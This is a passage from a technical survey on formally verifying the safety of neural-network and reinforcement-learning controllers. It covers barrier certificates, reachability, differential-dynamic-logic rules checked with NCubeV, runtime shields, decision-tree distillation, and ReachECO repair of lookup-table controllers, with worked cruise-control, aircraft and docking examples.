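These results need care when the aim is to avoid bad states. A function that falls everywhere in a box does not keep the system inside the box. One of the benchmarks follows the equations

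    rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂
    rate of change of x₂ = −x₂

and Yarbrough and colleagues certify it for values from −10 to 10. From the corner where both variables are 10, x₁ rises above 8,000 before it returns to zero. A safety proof has to use a level set of V that fits inside the box, or show that trajectories cannot cross the sides. Li and colleagues include this requirement in their conditions.

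Other work also aims at tighter bounds. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on the second and third derivatives of the certificate to reduce splitting, and reports tests on six systems with disturbances. It also reports that the amount of computation still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds directly to barrier functions.

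### Choosing between a certificate and a reach set

To compute a reach set, the user supplies the model, the initial states and a shape for the sets, such as a template. The user doesn't have to change the agent or train a second network. The result describes where the system can go, so the user can compare it with a different set of bad states without repeating the computation. If the computation fails to prove safety, the user can still see the step and the region where the overapproximation touched a bad state.

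To find a certificate, the user must choose a bounded region, a network architecture, training samples and several tolerances, and must often be willing to retrain the agent. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification instead of removing it. The user gets a compact proof that someone else can check without repeating the search. The proof also covers every starting state with B ≤ 0, which may include far more states than the user asked for. For instance, the cruise-control certificate covers a car that starts 33 m behind the other at 8 m/s, although the smallest permitted starting gap is 40 m.

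A reach-set computation must cover more steps when the system takes longer to settle. The cruise-control proofs of Bacci and colleagues needed hundreds of steps on average, whereas a certificate always requires checking only one. But a certificate has to hold throughout its region, while a reach-set computation examines only the states it reaches. Certificates are therefore most attractive when the system settles slowly and a simple function describes its safe states.

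If retraining changes the agent, the user has to recompute the reach set from scratch, but the old certificate may still work. To find out, the user can put the new controller into the step condition and run the verifier once. If the check succeeds, the certificate proves the new controller safe too, because the start and bad conditions do not involve the controller and so still hold.

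## Safe-action rules proved in advance, for checking or overriding the network

One can first prove that every agent obeying a certain rule about its actions is safe for all time, without analyzing any particular network. One can then check that a given network obeys the rule, or replace any of its actions that break it.

### One rule for every cruise control

In the simplified cruise control, braking leaves the margin h unchanged and accelerating lowers it by 0.2v + 0.01. For speeds of zero and above, the rule is therefore

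    accelerate only if h > 0.2v + 0.01

The agent may brake at any time. At negative speeds, accelerating raises h, so no restriction is needed. An agent that obeys the rule keeps both h and the gap positive, so "h > 0" is an inductive invariant for every such agent.

This proof is shorter than the one in the first section because it needs no limits on speed and gap. Those limits excluded states where the network accelerates too late, and the rule already forbids that acceleration. The rule still leaves the agent a lot of freedom. At 8 m/s, it permits acceleration at any gap above 34.01 m, while the network accelerates only once the gap reaches 41 m. It forbids only actions that leave h at zero or below, after which even full braking ends in a crash.

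To check the network, we ask whether its guard for "accelerate" lies inside the rule. A violation is a state with

    h > 0,   the network accelerates,   h ≤ 0.2v + 0.01

This query covers a single decision, with one copy of the network and no next state, because the proof of the rule already accounts for how the cars move.

The query does have a solution, but it is an unreachable state, like the false starts in the inductive proof. At a gap of 50 m and a closing speed of 9.8 m/s, the network accelerates with a margin of 1.49 m, although the rule requires more than 1.97 m. Adding the known limit d ≤ 45 excludes this state and the check succeeds, so this method still needs part of the longer proof.

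### Proving a rule for continuous motion

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for stating and proving such rules. Its statements contain small programs, and the rule for the cruise control looks like this:

    h > 0  →  [ ( brake ∪ (?(h > 0.2v + 0.01); accelerate) )* ]  d > 0

The sign ∪ means a free choice between two programs. A question mark lets a run continue only if the condition holds, and the star repeats the program any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole line means that if h is positive now, the gap is positive after any number of steps, whichever permitted actions the agent takes. A control envelope is the part inside the star that describes the permitted actions.

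The programs may also contain differential equations, so a proof can cover every instant between two decisions. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use a cruise control that decides at least every T seconds and brakes with a strength of B. If w is the closing speed, the agent may keep its speed only if

    d − Tw > w²/(2B)

The left side is the gap at the latest time the next decision can occur, and the right side is the stopping distance. With B = 1 m/s², T = 0.1 s and w = 8 m/s, the current gap must be more than 32.8 m. The proof treats B and T as symbols, so it holds for all positive values of both.

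In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove a rule for a highway lane where the car in front may brake or accelerate at any moment, within its physical limits. The rule compares where the two cars would stop, assuming the strongest possible brakes for the front car and the weakest guaranteed brakes for the rear car. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s, the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the rear car at no less than 6 m/s². The front car needs 56.25 m to stop and the rear car needs 75 m, so the gap must be more than 18.75 m even if the rear car brakes at once. If the rear car holds its speed for another half second before braking, it needs 15 m more.

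The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks every step of such a proof. It is interactive, and someone usually has to supply the rule and the invariant, so *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers* reuses rules from the control literature. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes a way to reduce the manual work by computing the envelope numerically and then confirming it with a proof in differential dynamic logic.

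### From the rule to a query about the network

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, connects a proved rule to a network. It uses an existing procedure, ModelPlex, to translate the envelope into an arithmetic formula that relates the state before a decision to the chosen action. The query is then whether the network's action violates this formula in any state inside the invariant. If it never does, the safety theorem also holds for the network, because the envelope permits every action the network takes inside the invariant.

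VerSAILLE can restrict the query to the range of inputs on which the network was trained, but the theorem then covers a run only while its inputs stay in that range. This is the same restriction as the earlier condition d ≤ 45, and a proof for unbounded time has to justify it separately.

These queries are hard for ordinary network verifiers, which accept only linear constraints in a fixed format. Stopping distances contain squares, and real rules combine many cases with "and" and "or". A tool called NCubeV handles such queries in four steps:

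1. It encloses each curved constraint between straight pieces.
2. It divides the input space into regions and collects all the forbidden outputs for each one, so that the verifier examines each region only once.
3. An ordinary verifier, nnenum, lists every part of a region where the network might break the rule. Within each part, the network is linear.
4. A solver for exact polynomial arithmetic decides whether the part contains a real violation. It needs variables only for the network's inputs, because a linear formula replaces the network there.

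In the simplified cruise control, the rule's boundary is a curve in gap d and speed v. For speeds from 0 to 8.8 m/s, the straight line d = 4.65v + 0.01 lies on or above this curve. The network accelerates only where d is at least 5v + 1, which is always above the line, so the third step finds nothing. Another network might accelerate at 4 m/s with a gap of 15 m. That is less than the 18.61 m the line requires, but the fourth step would show that the rule itself requires only 9.01 m.

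The second step matters greatly for complicated rules. For one aircraft network, splitting the query into every combination of its conditions could produce 39 trillion smaller queries, while NCubeV generated about 19,000.

For ReLU networks and bounded input ranges, NCubeV is sound and complete, so given enough time it always determines whether the network obeys the rule. This doesn't contradict the undecidability results, because the closed loop may be safe even when the network breaks the rule.

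### What the checks found

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks, one with two layers of 64 ReLU units and one with four. Checking each of these and a retrained version took up to five minutes, depending on the network and on how finely the tool approximated the curves. The larger network produced unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and a simulation started in one of the unsafe regions ended in a crash.

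They then retrained it, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the tool confirmed that the network obeyed the rule everywhere except at distances below 0.08 with a relative speed close to zero. Their comparison with other tools ignores this exception and lists the retrained network as obeying the rule in 100% of the state space. The guarantee for unbounded time requires a backup controller that brakes in the excepted region.

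In that comparison, four reachability tools were given 0.009% of the state space, and only NNV proved safety at all, for 0.1 seconds. The unusual setting probably explains part of the failure, since CORA, JuliaReach and NNV all prove the competition's cruise-control benchmark safe for five seconds. Braking and acceleration in the comparison both have a strength of 100, which would be about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

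The aircraft networks took hours to check. There is one network for each previous advisory, as in VerticalCAS, and each has six layers of 45 units. The rule comes from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues, and the check assumes that the other aircraft flies level.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Unsafe regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Obeys the rule | – | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Obeys the rule | – | 0.28 h |
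| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing as the system advised when the network issues an advisory to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. A different advisory would have kept them apart.

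The two positive results are narrow. The check does not cover the decision to give no advice, and a partial search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft climbs or descends. An encounter can also pass from a safe network to an unsafe one, because each advisory determines which network makes the next decision. For "do not climb", the fourth step's exact arithmetic was essential because the straight-line approximation alone produced spurious counterexamples.

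Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS safe for unbounded time, also against an aircraft in level flight. Their result is compatible with that of the rule check, because the rule check covers every state in the invariant, including combinations of height, speed and previous advisory that the networks might never reach from a permitted start. The two analyses also model the pilot's response differently.

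A third experiment shows that a good test record can be weak evidence of safety. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew for 30,000 steps without a crash. The check then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions cause trouble only after particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind in training and testing almost never produced.

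Prebet and colleagues' proof for the highway task assumes that "brake" slows the car down, but in the task's simulator the action lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore "brake" to a target of 15 m/s and speed up. The rule did not apply to agents trained this way, so the researchers trained new networks whose actions set the acceleration directly. The check found these unsafe too. Checking the first network took 3.6 hours, and 538 of the violations found led to crashes in the simulator's default setting.

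### Overriding the network with a shield

A component called a shield can also enforce the rule while the agent runs, by replacing any action not known to be safe. In the cruise control, the shield would compute h at each step and replace "accelerate" with "brake" whenever the rule forbids acceleration.

The flawed network from earlier, which switches at d = 3v + 1, crashes from a gap of 40.1 m without the shield. With the shield, the car accelerates for four steps, reaching 8.4 m/s at a gap of 36.84 m. The margin is then 1.14 m and the rule requires more than 1.69 m, so the shield brakes, overriding 26 of the network's decisions in a row. From 5.8 m/s the network brakes without being overridden, and the car settles about a metre behind the other. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the same shield would protect an untrained one.

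Shields are also useful during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes a shield that lists the safe actions before each decision and lets the agent choose freely among them as it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines this idea with rules proved in differential dynamic logic. To handle cases where the model is wrong, a monitor compares the latest change of state with the model's equations at every step. The agent may choose only permitted actions while the two agree, but it may choose any action when they disagree, because the proof no longer applies.

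Fulton and Platzer's theorem guarantees safety during and after training, as long as the environment behaves as modelled. Outside the model, they offer only preliminary experiments, in which rewarding the agent for returning to modelled behaviour reduced the number of unsafe states. Lifting all restrictions when the model fails can also be the wrong response. If the lead car in the cruise control example brakes, it violates the assumption of constant speed, and the agent is then free to accelerate towards it. A rule that allows for a braking lead car, like the highway rule, avoids this. When Prebet and colleagues applied the method, their simulator differed from the model so often that the monitor would have switched the shield off in most states, so they checked only whether the state was still inside the invariant.

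All of these shields need reliable values for quantities such as gap and speed. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the reliance on such handcrafted states a major drawback, since many agents receive only camera images.

### Simulating a backup policy

A shield doesn't need a formula for the safe actions if it has a backup policy that it can simulate quickly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes how this works. The shield computes the state that the network's action would lead to, then simulates the backup policy from that state for up to N steps. If the simulated run avoids unsafe states and reaches a set where the backup policy is known to be safe forever, the shield accepts the network's action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

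In the cruise control, the backup policy would be to keep braking. Once the closing speed is zero and the gap is positive, braking is safe forever because the car only falls further behind. At a closing speed of 8.4 m/s and a gap of 36.84 m, one more step of acceleration leads to 8.5 m/s and 36.00 m. Stopping from there takes 36.55 m, so the simulation ends in a crash and the shield brakes. The rule gives the same answer, but the simulation doesn't require anyone to derive h.

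Safety for unbounded time again follows by induction. Whenever the shield accepts an action, the backup policy has a safe run from the next state. If the shield rejects the next action, the system follows that run. The choice of N therefore affects only performance. With N = 50, the simulation could not brake the car to a standstill from more than 4.9 m/s, so the shield would make the car slow down needlessly but would still prevent a crash.

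Bastani chose this approach for robots that meet new obstacles. A proof in advance would have to cover every arrangement of obstacles, whereas the shield checks only the one the robot currently faces. Wang and Althoff's planner, which always keeps a fail-safe trajectory ready, is based on the same reasoning. Bastani's backup policy has two parts. The first steers the robot towards a resting point, and reinforcement learning can train it without any proof because the simulation tests it each time. The second keeps the robot near that point and does need a proof.

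The method assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly, because a single simulated run would not be enough if there were disturbances. The proof for unstable resting points, such as an upright pole, also requires the equations to be polynomial. For other systems, such as the cart-pole, Bastani uses a polynomial approximation. He acknowledges that this loses the theoretical guarantee but expects safety to hold in practice.

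### Making interventions less costly

A shield that steps in only at the last moment can leave the agent stuck. If a new obstacle blocks the shortest route a robot learned, the robot drives up to it, the shield stops it, and the robot tries again. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this by having the shield look several steps ahead. If the agent's plan is not provably safe for the next N steps, the program simulates possible routes, including the shield's own interventions. It uses the results to update a temporary copy of the agent's reward estimates, then chooses an action based on that copy. The shield still checks this action, so errors in the simulated rewards cannot make the system unsafe. In grid worlds, looking even a few steps ahead was often enough to find the best route. The method assumes a finite set of states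 and a given fallback controller.

A fixed shield may also be too cautious for the agent it protects. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) update the shield and its invariant as the agent learns, and report better policies than with a fixed shield.

We can also build the rule into the actions. In the cruise control, we could replace "accelerate" with "accelerate if the rule permits it, otherwise brake". Every agent that chooses between this action and "brake" is then safe, whatever it has learned. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a hovering quadcopter. Each action selects one of several feedback controllers, and each controller is meant to keep the quadcopter inside the same safe set. The agent can then switch freely between them without a shield.

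Their proof doesn't quite establish this. It gives each controller its own Lyapunov function and therefore its own invariant set, but a state inside one set may lie outside another. Suppose one controller moves the state slowly inwards along the ellipses x² + 4y² = constant, and another along 4x² + y² = constant. Starting from (0, 1), the first can bring the state to almost (2, 0). If the agent then switches controllers, the second can bring the state to almost (0, 4), nearly four times as far from the centre as it started, even though each controller is stable on its own. The guarantee needs a single set that is invariant under every controller, which Tsai and colleagues require in their problem statement.

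### Checking or shielding

Checking a network against a rule requires access to its weights, and the network has to be fairly small. The largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 ReLUs. If the check fails, someone has to retrain the network or find a better invariant. Once it succeeds, the agent can run alone, and the check adds no computation after deployment.

A shield works with networks of any size, even if nobody can inspect their weights, and it keeps working after retraining. But it becomes part of the closed loop, so its sensors, software and timing must be right at every step for as long as the system runs. Prebet and colleagues describe VeriPhy, a tool that removes one source of error by generating the monitoring code together with a proof that its arithmetic is correct. The shield also needs a safe action to fall back on, which may not be obvious for every system.

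Checking the network can be combined with shielding it. For the retrained cruise-control network, the check covered everything except a small corner of the state space, so a shield would have to act only there. Since the cars would then be almost touching and moving at nearly the same speed, braking would reduce performance very little.

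## Policies with exact guards by construction, and their repair

The guards of a trained ReLU network are hard to compute because their shapes result from training rather than design. A policy whose guards are simple by construction, such as a decision tree, avoids this work. Each internal node of the tree compares one variable with a threshold ("is the gap at least 41 m?"), and the results lead to a leaf that specifies an action. Each leaf covers a box of states, so an action's guard is a union of boxes.

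In the simplified cruise control, the network switches along the slanted line d = 5v + 1, which a tree can follow only in steps. One possible tree applies this rule for every whole number k:

    if k ≤ v < k + 1:   accelerate if d ≥ 5k + 6, otherwise brake

At 7.9 m/s, this tree accelerates at gaps of 41 m or more, and the network at 40.5 m or more. The tree accelerates only where the network does, so the proof from the first section applies with small changes.

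Safety remains undecidable even with simple guards. A tree can test which line a two-counter machine is on and whether a counter is zero, so it can simulate the machine just as a network can.

### Distilling a network into a tree

Decision trees are difficult to train by trial and error. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore trains a network first and then a tree that imitates it, which is called distillation. Its algorithm, VIPER, repeatedly runs the latest tree in the environment, records what the network would have done in each state, adds these examples to its data and trains a new tree. The data therefore include situations that arise only from the tree's own mistakes.

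VIPER also weights each state by how much reward the worst action would lose there. A state where a car is about to hit an obstacle gets a large weight, and one where the car is alone on a straight road gets a small one. The tree can then stay small because it doesn't need to be accurate on unimportant decisions. For a perfect score on the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while an earlier imitation method without the weights needed 7,967.

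Bastani and colleagues proved safety for unbounded time on a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The player loses if the paddle misses the ball. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half should be back there within 40 steps. A solver checked this for every such start. Each return counts as a new start, so checking 40 steps is enough to cover unbounded time.

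The first check failed because the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Adding one node to the 31-node tree fixed this, and so did making the paddle one unit longer. With either change, the proof took less than five seconds.

Their safety proof for a cart-pole tree is weaker because it covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the dynamics without bounding the approximation error. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and picked three with nearly perfect scores. All three passed a ten-step check, but two had real failures before step 200. For one of these two, only 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to failures, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed them.

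The same work shows that verification can remain difficult even when the guards are exact. Its verifier cuts each box of states along the tree's thresholds, which adds no error, and then bounds the motion of each piece with interval arithmetic. If a box slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf, it splits into two pieces with different actions, and both can split again later. König and colleagues retrained their trees from states that led to possible violations, which raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. But the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a version of the mountain car, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps from every permitted start.

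These checks cover only the moments when the policy makes a decision. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, instead propagate sets of states through a tree in continuous time, which also covers the time in between. According to König and colleagues, earlier proofs for the mountain car, including theirs, covered only 15 to 30% of the starting positions. For unbounded time, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) applied policy predicate abstraction to ensembles of trees, using a solver designed for trees.

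### A proof about the copy does not cover the original

Suppose the cruise-control network has the defect described earlier and accelerates in a one-centimetre-wide strip of states where the speed is 8 m/s and 33 m are left. The examples used for distillation would probably miss the strip, so the tree would brake there. The network could then still crash the car, even with a correct proof that the tree is safe.

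A distilled copy can also have a flaw that the original network lacks. Bastani and colleagues found such a flaw in their decision tree for toy Pong, although they could not rule out other flaws in the network. Showing that a copy is safe or unsafe therefore settles the matter only if the copy is the policy that runs.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) aims to convert a network into a tree that computes exactly the same function, so that a proof about the tree would also hold for the network. But its verification problems have a finite horizon.

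### Programs that override the network

A verified copy can also protect the network it came from. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, distil the network into a short program, prove the program safe for unbounded time, and use it as a shield. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, their search found this program:

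    action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

The search changes the two coefficients at random, simulates the result and moves towards values that imitate the network more closely, with a large penalty for unsafe states. A solver then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate, usually of degree four. The network does not appear in this problem, so its size makes no difference.

If the solver finds no certificate, the method halves the region of starting states and tries again. It then picks a starting state that no invariant covers yet and searches for another formula. The finished program uses the first formula inside the first invariant, the second formula in the rest of the second invariant, and so on. Each formula runs only inside its own invariant and keeps the system there, so the union of the invariants is also an invariant, a protection that the quadcopter agent in the previous section lacked.

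While the system runs, the shield predicts the state the network's action would lead to. It uses that action if the state is in the invariant, and otherwise uses the program's action. On a pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of upright, the network alone failed in 60 of 1,000 runs. With the shield it never failed, and the program intervened in 65 of five million decisions.

Zhu and colleagues found programs and invariants for all 15 of their systems, which had between 2 and 18 state variables. The largest network for these systems had 1,200 hidden units, and further tests with altered environments used networks with 2,100. Keeping the network helped on the cart-pole, where the shielded network took 681 steps on average to settle and the program alone took 1,913. The shield was most intrusive on the system with 18 variables, where it intervened almost 94,000 times and added 21% to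 the running time.

### Training on a finite partition

To run the same policy that was proved safe, without a shield, we need to train it with simple guards. One way is to divide the state space into policy cells and give the network only the cell that contains the current state, so that it chooses the same action throughout each cell. Bak and Tran's rounding had the same effect, but they added it to networks that were already trained, whereas here the agent learns with the rounding in place.

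Kresse and colleagues describe two methods of this kind. Trainify, by Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), trains a network on a partition and checks the result with a model checker. If the check fails, Trainify refines the partition and trains again. BBReach, by Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2024), keeps the partition fixed and computes the reachable states.

This computation is much simpler than for an ordinary network. A box of states inside one cell has a single action, which the program finds by running the network once. It moves the box according to the dynamics and cuts the result along the cell boundaries. With the cruise-control tree from the beginning of this section, whose leaves serve as cells, the first two steps are:

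    brake:        d in [40, 45],     v = 8     →   d′ in [39.2, 44.2],     v′ = 7.9
    accelerate:   d in [41, 44.2],   v = 7.9   →   d′ in [40.21, 43.41],   v′ = 8.0
    brake:        d in [39.2, 41],   v = 7.9   →   d′ in [38.41, 40.21],   v′ = 7.8

The method of Bacci and colleagues would solve a separate optimisation problem for each of these bounds. The boxes also don't have to be enlarged to fill whole cells, so they avoid the rounding error that inflated the stopping distance in the earlier grid example. Some error usually remains, because boxes cannot represent how variables depend on each other. BBReach merges boxes that share a cell to limit their number.

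### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, build the partition into the policy. Their controllers are digital circuits without weights or multiplications. The first stage compares each observation with a list of thresholds and outputs one bit per threshold. With thresholds at 10, 20, 30 and 40 m, a gap of 23 m becomes 1100. The next two layers are small lookup tables that each read six bits and return a stored bit. The last stage counts the 1s assigned to each part of the action, such as steering or acceleration, and looks up the value for that count.

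All states between the same neighbouring thresholds produce the same bits and therefore the same action, so the policy cells are boxes. A table's output jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient to adjust the tables and the wiring between them.

The controllers scored about as well as standard networks on four of five simulated robot tasks. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, they scored 7,500, compared with 11,500 for standard networks. The restricted form can therefore still learn difficult tasks, but the verified examples below are much smaller than these. A programmable chip computes each of the controllers' actions in 20 to 30 nanoseconds.

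### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Most verification methods stop when a proof fails, and retraining the controller may introduce new faults elsewhere. ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, instead uses the failed computation to decide which cells need a different action. (An engineering change order, or ECO, is a small late change to a finished circuit.) It keeps a list of losing states, from which no available action can prevent a violation forever. At first the list may contain only the bad states. The method repeats these steps:

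1. Move every box forward by one decision. Compute an overapproximation of the states at the next decision and another of all the states on the way there.
2. Collect the failing boxes, which are those that might pass through a bad state or arrive in a known losing state.
3. For each failing box, search for another action that avoids this.
4. If there is none, go back to the box's predecessor and search again, now for a safe continuation that is one decision longer. Every box that could result from an action must itself have a safe next action.
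5. Choose one action for each cell so that all the continuations found so far work together, and resume from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Suppose a car in the simplified cruise control starts 33 m behind the other at 8 m/s, and the policy wrongly accelerates once before braking. The car crashes at step 69, after 68 steps of braking. At the last decision before the crash, neither action can prevent it. If no losing states are known, the search has to return to the first decision and show that braking there is safe for 69 steps. If the list of losing states already contains every state with h ≤ 0, the acceleration fails at once, and a search of depth one replaces it with braking.

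ReachECO can add to the list as it runs. If every action from a box leads entirely into losing states, the box is losing too, and later searches can stop when they reach it.

Two continuations may require different actions in the same cell. For example, a robot facing an obstacle might have to steer left from one part of a cell and right from another. ReachECO therefore stores all the safe continuations it finds, and a constraint solver searches for a combination that gives each cell one action, preferably close to the original. If no combination works, the method goes back further in time for the conflicting boxes. It fails only when the conflict reaches the starting states.

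Merging boxes can also cause a false alarm. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the step without merging and drops the alarm if the failure disappears.

The proof covers unbounded time if all the new boxes lie inside those of the previous step. As explained earlier, a system that cycles might never pass this test. But the test works well when the starting region already contains nearly every safe state, because the sets then tend to shrink.

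### The patch and its guarantees

For a controller made of lookup tables, the repair is a small additional circuit. The thresholds already identify the current cell, so a few logic gates can detect whether it is a repaired one. A memory then supplies a correction, which the circuit adds to the count of ones before the final lookup. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the controller behaves exactly as before. The added circuit runs in parallel with the controller and adds no delay.

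The result resembles a shield that acts only in listed cells, except that the controller needs no separate safety computation while it runs. Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the procedure:

- **Soundness:** if ReachECO returns a controller with a horizon, the controller is safe in the model for that horizon, which may be infinite.
- **Termination:** with finitely many cells and actions and a finite limit T on the number of steps, ReachECO always stops. Each new constraint excludes the controller that just failed, and there are only finitely many controllers to exclude.
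- **Completeness:** suppose the search tries every action, and some policy on the same cells is safe for T steps according to the method's own overapproximations without merging. ReachECO then returns a certified controller.

The last two theorems assume that the constraint solver always finds a combination if one exists. Completeness guarantees a proof only for T steps, so it does not conflict with the undecidability results. In practice, trying every action takes too much computation, so the guarantee covers only policies whose actions the search tries.

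### Cruise control

The cruise-control experiment uses the same dynamics as Teuber and colleagues' experiment, including the unusually strong brakes. The starting region covers about 96% of the states in which the car is approaching, is less than 100 m away and can still avoid a crash. Before repair, the five controllers crashed in 12 to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO certified all five as safe for unbounded time, including between decisions.

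The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, presumably because each crash subtracts 2,000 points and ends the run. These figures appear to come from the runs in which Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact losing states. Without that information, verification and repair took 19 seconds on average, but the search tried only full braking as an alternative, so the user still had to know which action was safest.

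With a starting region limited to 30 m and 11 alternative actions, keeping a growing list of losing states cut the average time from 163 seconds to 29 seconds. At 100 m, the search needed a depth of at least 11, and 11 actions were no longer feasible, since 11 choices at each of 11 decisions give about 285 billion sequences.

The table compares repair methods at 100 m. NCubeV is the tool from the previous section that checks a network against a safe-action rule. The last column gives the share of states in which the repair changed the action.

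| Method | Losing states supplied | Certified | Time | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| BBReach with retraining | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| NCubeV with retraining | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| NCubeV with a patch network | Yes | Not checked | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

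The comparison with BBReach is the most informative about repair because both methods start from the same controllers and use the same kind of forward computation. Retraining changed the action almost everywhere, while ReachECO mostly changed it near the boundary of the losing states. The NCubeV rows are for an ordinary ReLU network with four layers of 64 units, so much of the difference in time probably comes from the type of controller. That network was also safer before repair, crashing in 13% of runs compared with an average of 25%. NCubeV could not check the patched network because it does not support the resulting architecture, and the 88 seconds cover only the repair.

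### Docking and driving around obstacles

The other two experiments end at a goal, so their proofs run until the system arrives.

| Task | State variables | Horizon of the proof | Controllers certified | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | Unbounded | 5 of 5 | 153 on average | 19 s |
| Docking2D | 4 | Until docked, over 850 steps | 3 of 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 min |
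| Car2D | 4 | Until the goal, at most 100 steps | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 s |

No tool in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition could verify Docking2D, its spacecraft task, from the full starting region. Kresse and colleagues start from a larger region, up to 120 m from the target along each axis, which includes the corner where the spacecraft is already close to the speed limit. The chain of certificates by Mandal and colleagues reached only 11 m. However, ReachECO worked on controllers trained in a form that suits it, while the competition tools had to analyse a given network, which remains unverified.

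One docking controller needed no repair. Another violated the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region. To repair it, ReachECO changed 3,309 of its roughly 690 million cells. Even these few changes nearly doubled the size of the circuit. A simpler repair that ignores which states are reachable would have needed a patch almost 20 times as large.

In Car2D, a car has to avoid two obstacles. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the forward computation found a possible violation at the third step. Simulated runs almost never visit some of the repaired cells, so the possible violation may be a rare fault or an artifact of the overapproximation, and the proof required the repair in either case.

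### What limits the method

All three systems have at most four state variables. With the docking controller's 161 thresholds per variable, a fifth variable would multiply the number of cells by 162. ReachECO examines only the cells that its boxes reach, but the number of those cells also tends to grow quickly with each added variable.

The search must also go deeper the longer a doomed system can continue before it violates the safety condition, so a policy for a vehicle with weak brakes is harder to repair than one for a vehicle with strong brakes. Knowing some of the losing states in advance helps greatly, as the cruise-control times show, but finding them may require the kind of analysis the method was meant to replace.

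Kresse and colleagues also derived the bounds on motion between decisions separately for each benchmark. They chose fairly coarse bounds that a graphics processor can compute quickly. A new system needs new bounds, and if these are too loose, ReachECO may change actions that were already safe or fail to find a repair.

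## Disturbances, random noise and numerical error

Every proof so far concerns a mathematical model, and a real system differs from its model in its physics, timing and arithmetic. The usual remedy is to let the model vary enough to cover these differences, then prove that the system stays safe under every variation the model allows.

### Model error as a disturbance

In the first equation of the closed loop, the disturbance c_t may take any value in a fixed set. An invariant must hold for every such value at every step. It then also covers errors in the model, such as worn brakes or an unmodelled headwind, as long as the real next state never differs from the predicted one by more than the set allows. The disturbances may come in any order, so the proof covers rare sequences, like the gusts that the airship almost never met in its test flights.

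Suppose the brakes in the simplified cruise control are up to 10% weaker than the model assumes. Braking may then lower the closing speed by only 0.09 m/s per step, and stopping from 8 m/s takes 36.0 m instead of 32.4 m. The proof from the first section still works, with small adjustments, if the margin h uses the longer stopping distance. If the brakes are 20% weaker, stopping takes 40.4 m. A car that starts 40 m behind the other then crashes even if it brakes at every step, so no invariant exists for any controller.

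A disturbance set allows the same disturbances at every step, regardless of what happened before, which can make it too pessimistic. If the lead car may brake at up to 1 m/s², the closing speed can rise by an extra 0.1 m/s at every step, which cancels the ego car's braking. The model then lets the lead car slow down forever, even after it has stopped. Adding the lead car's speed to the state, with a minimum of zero, removes these impossible runs.

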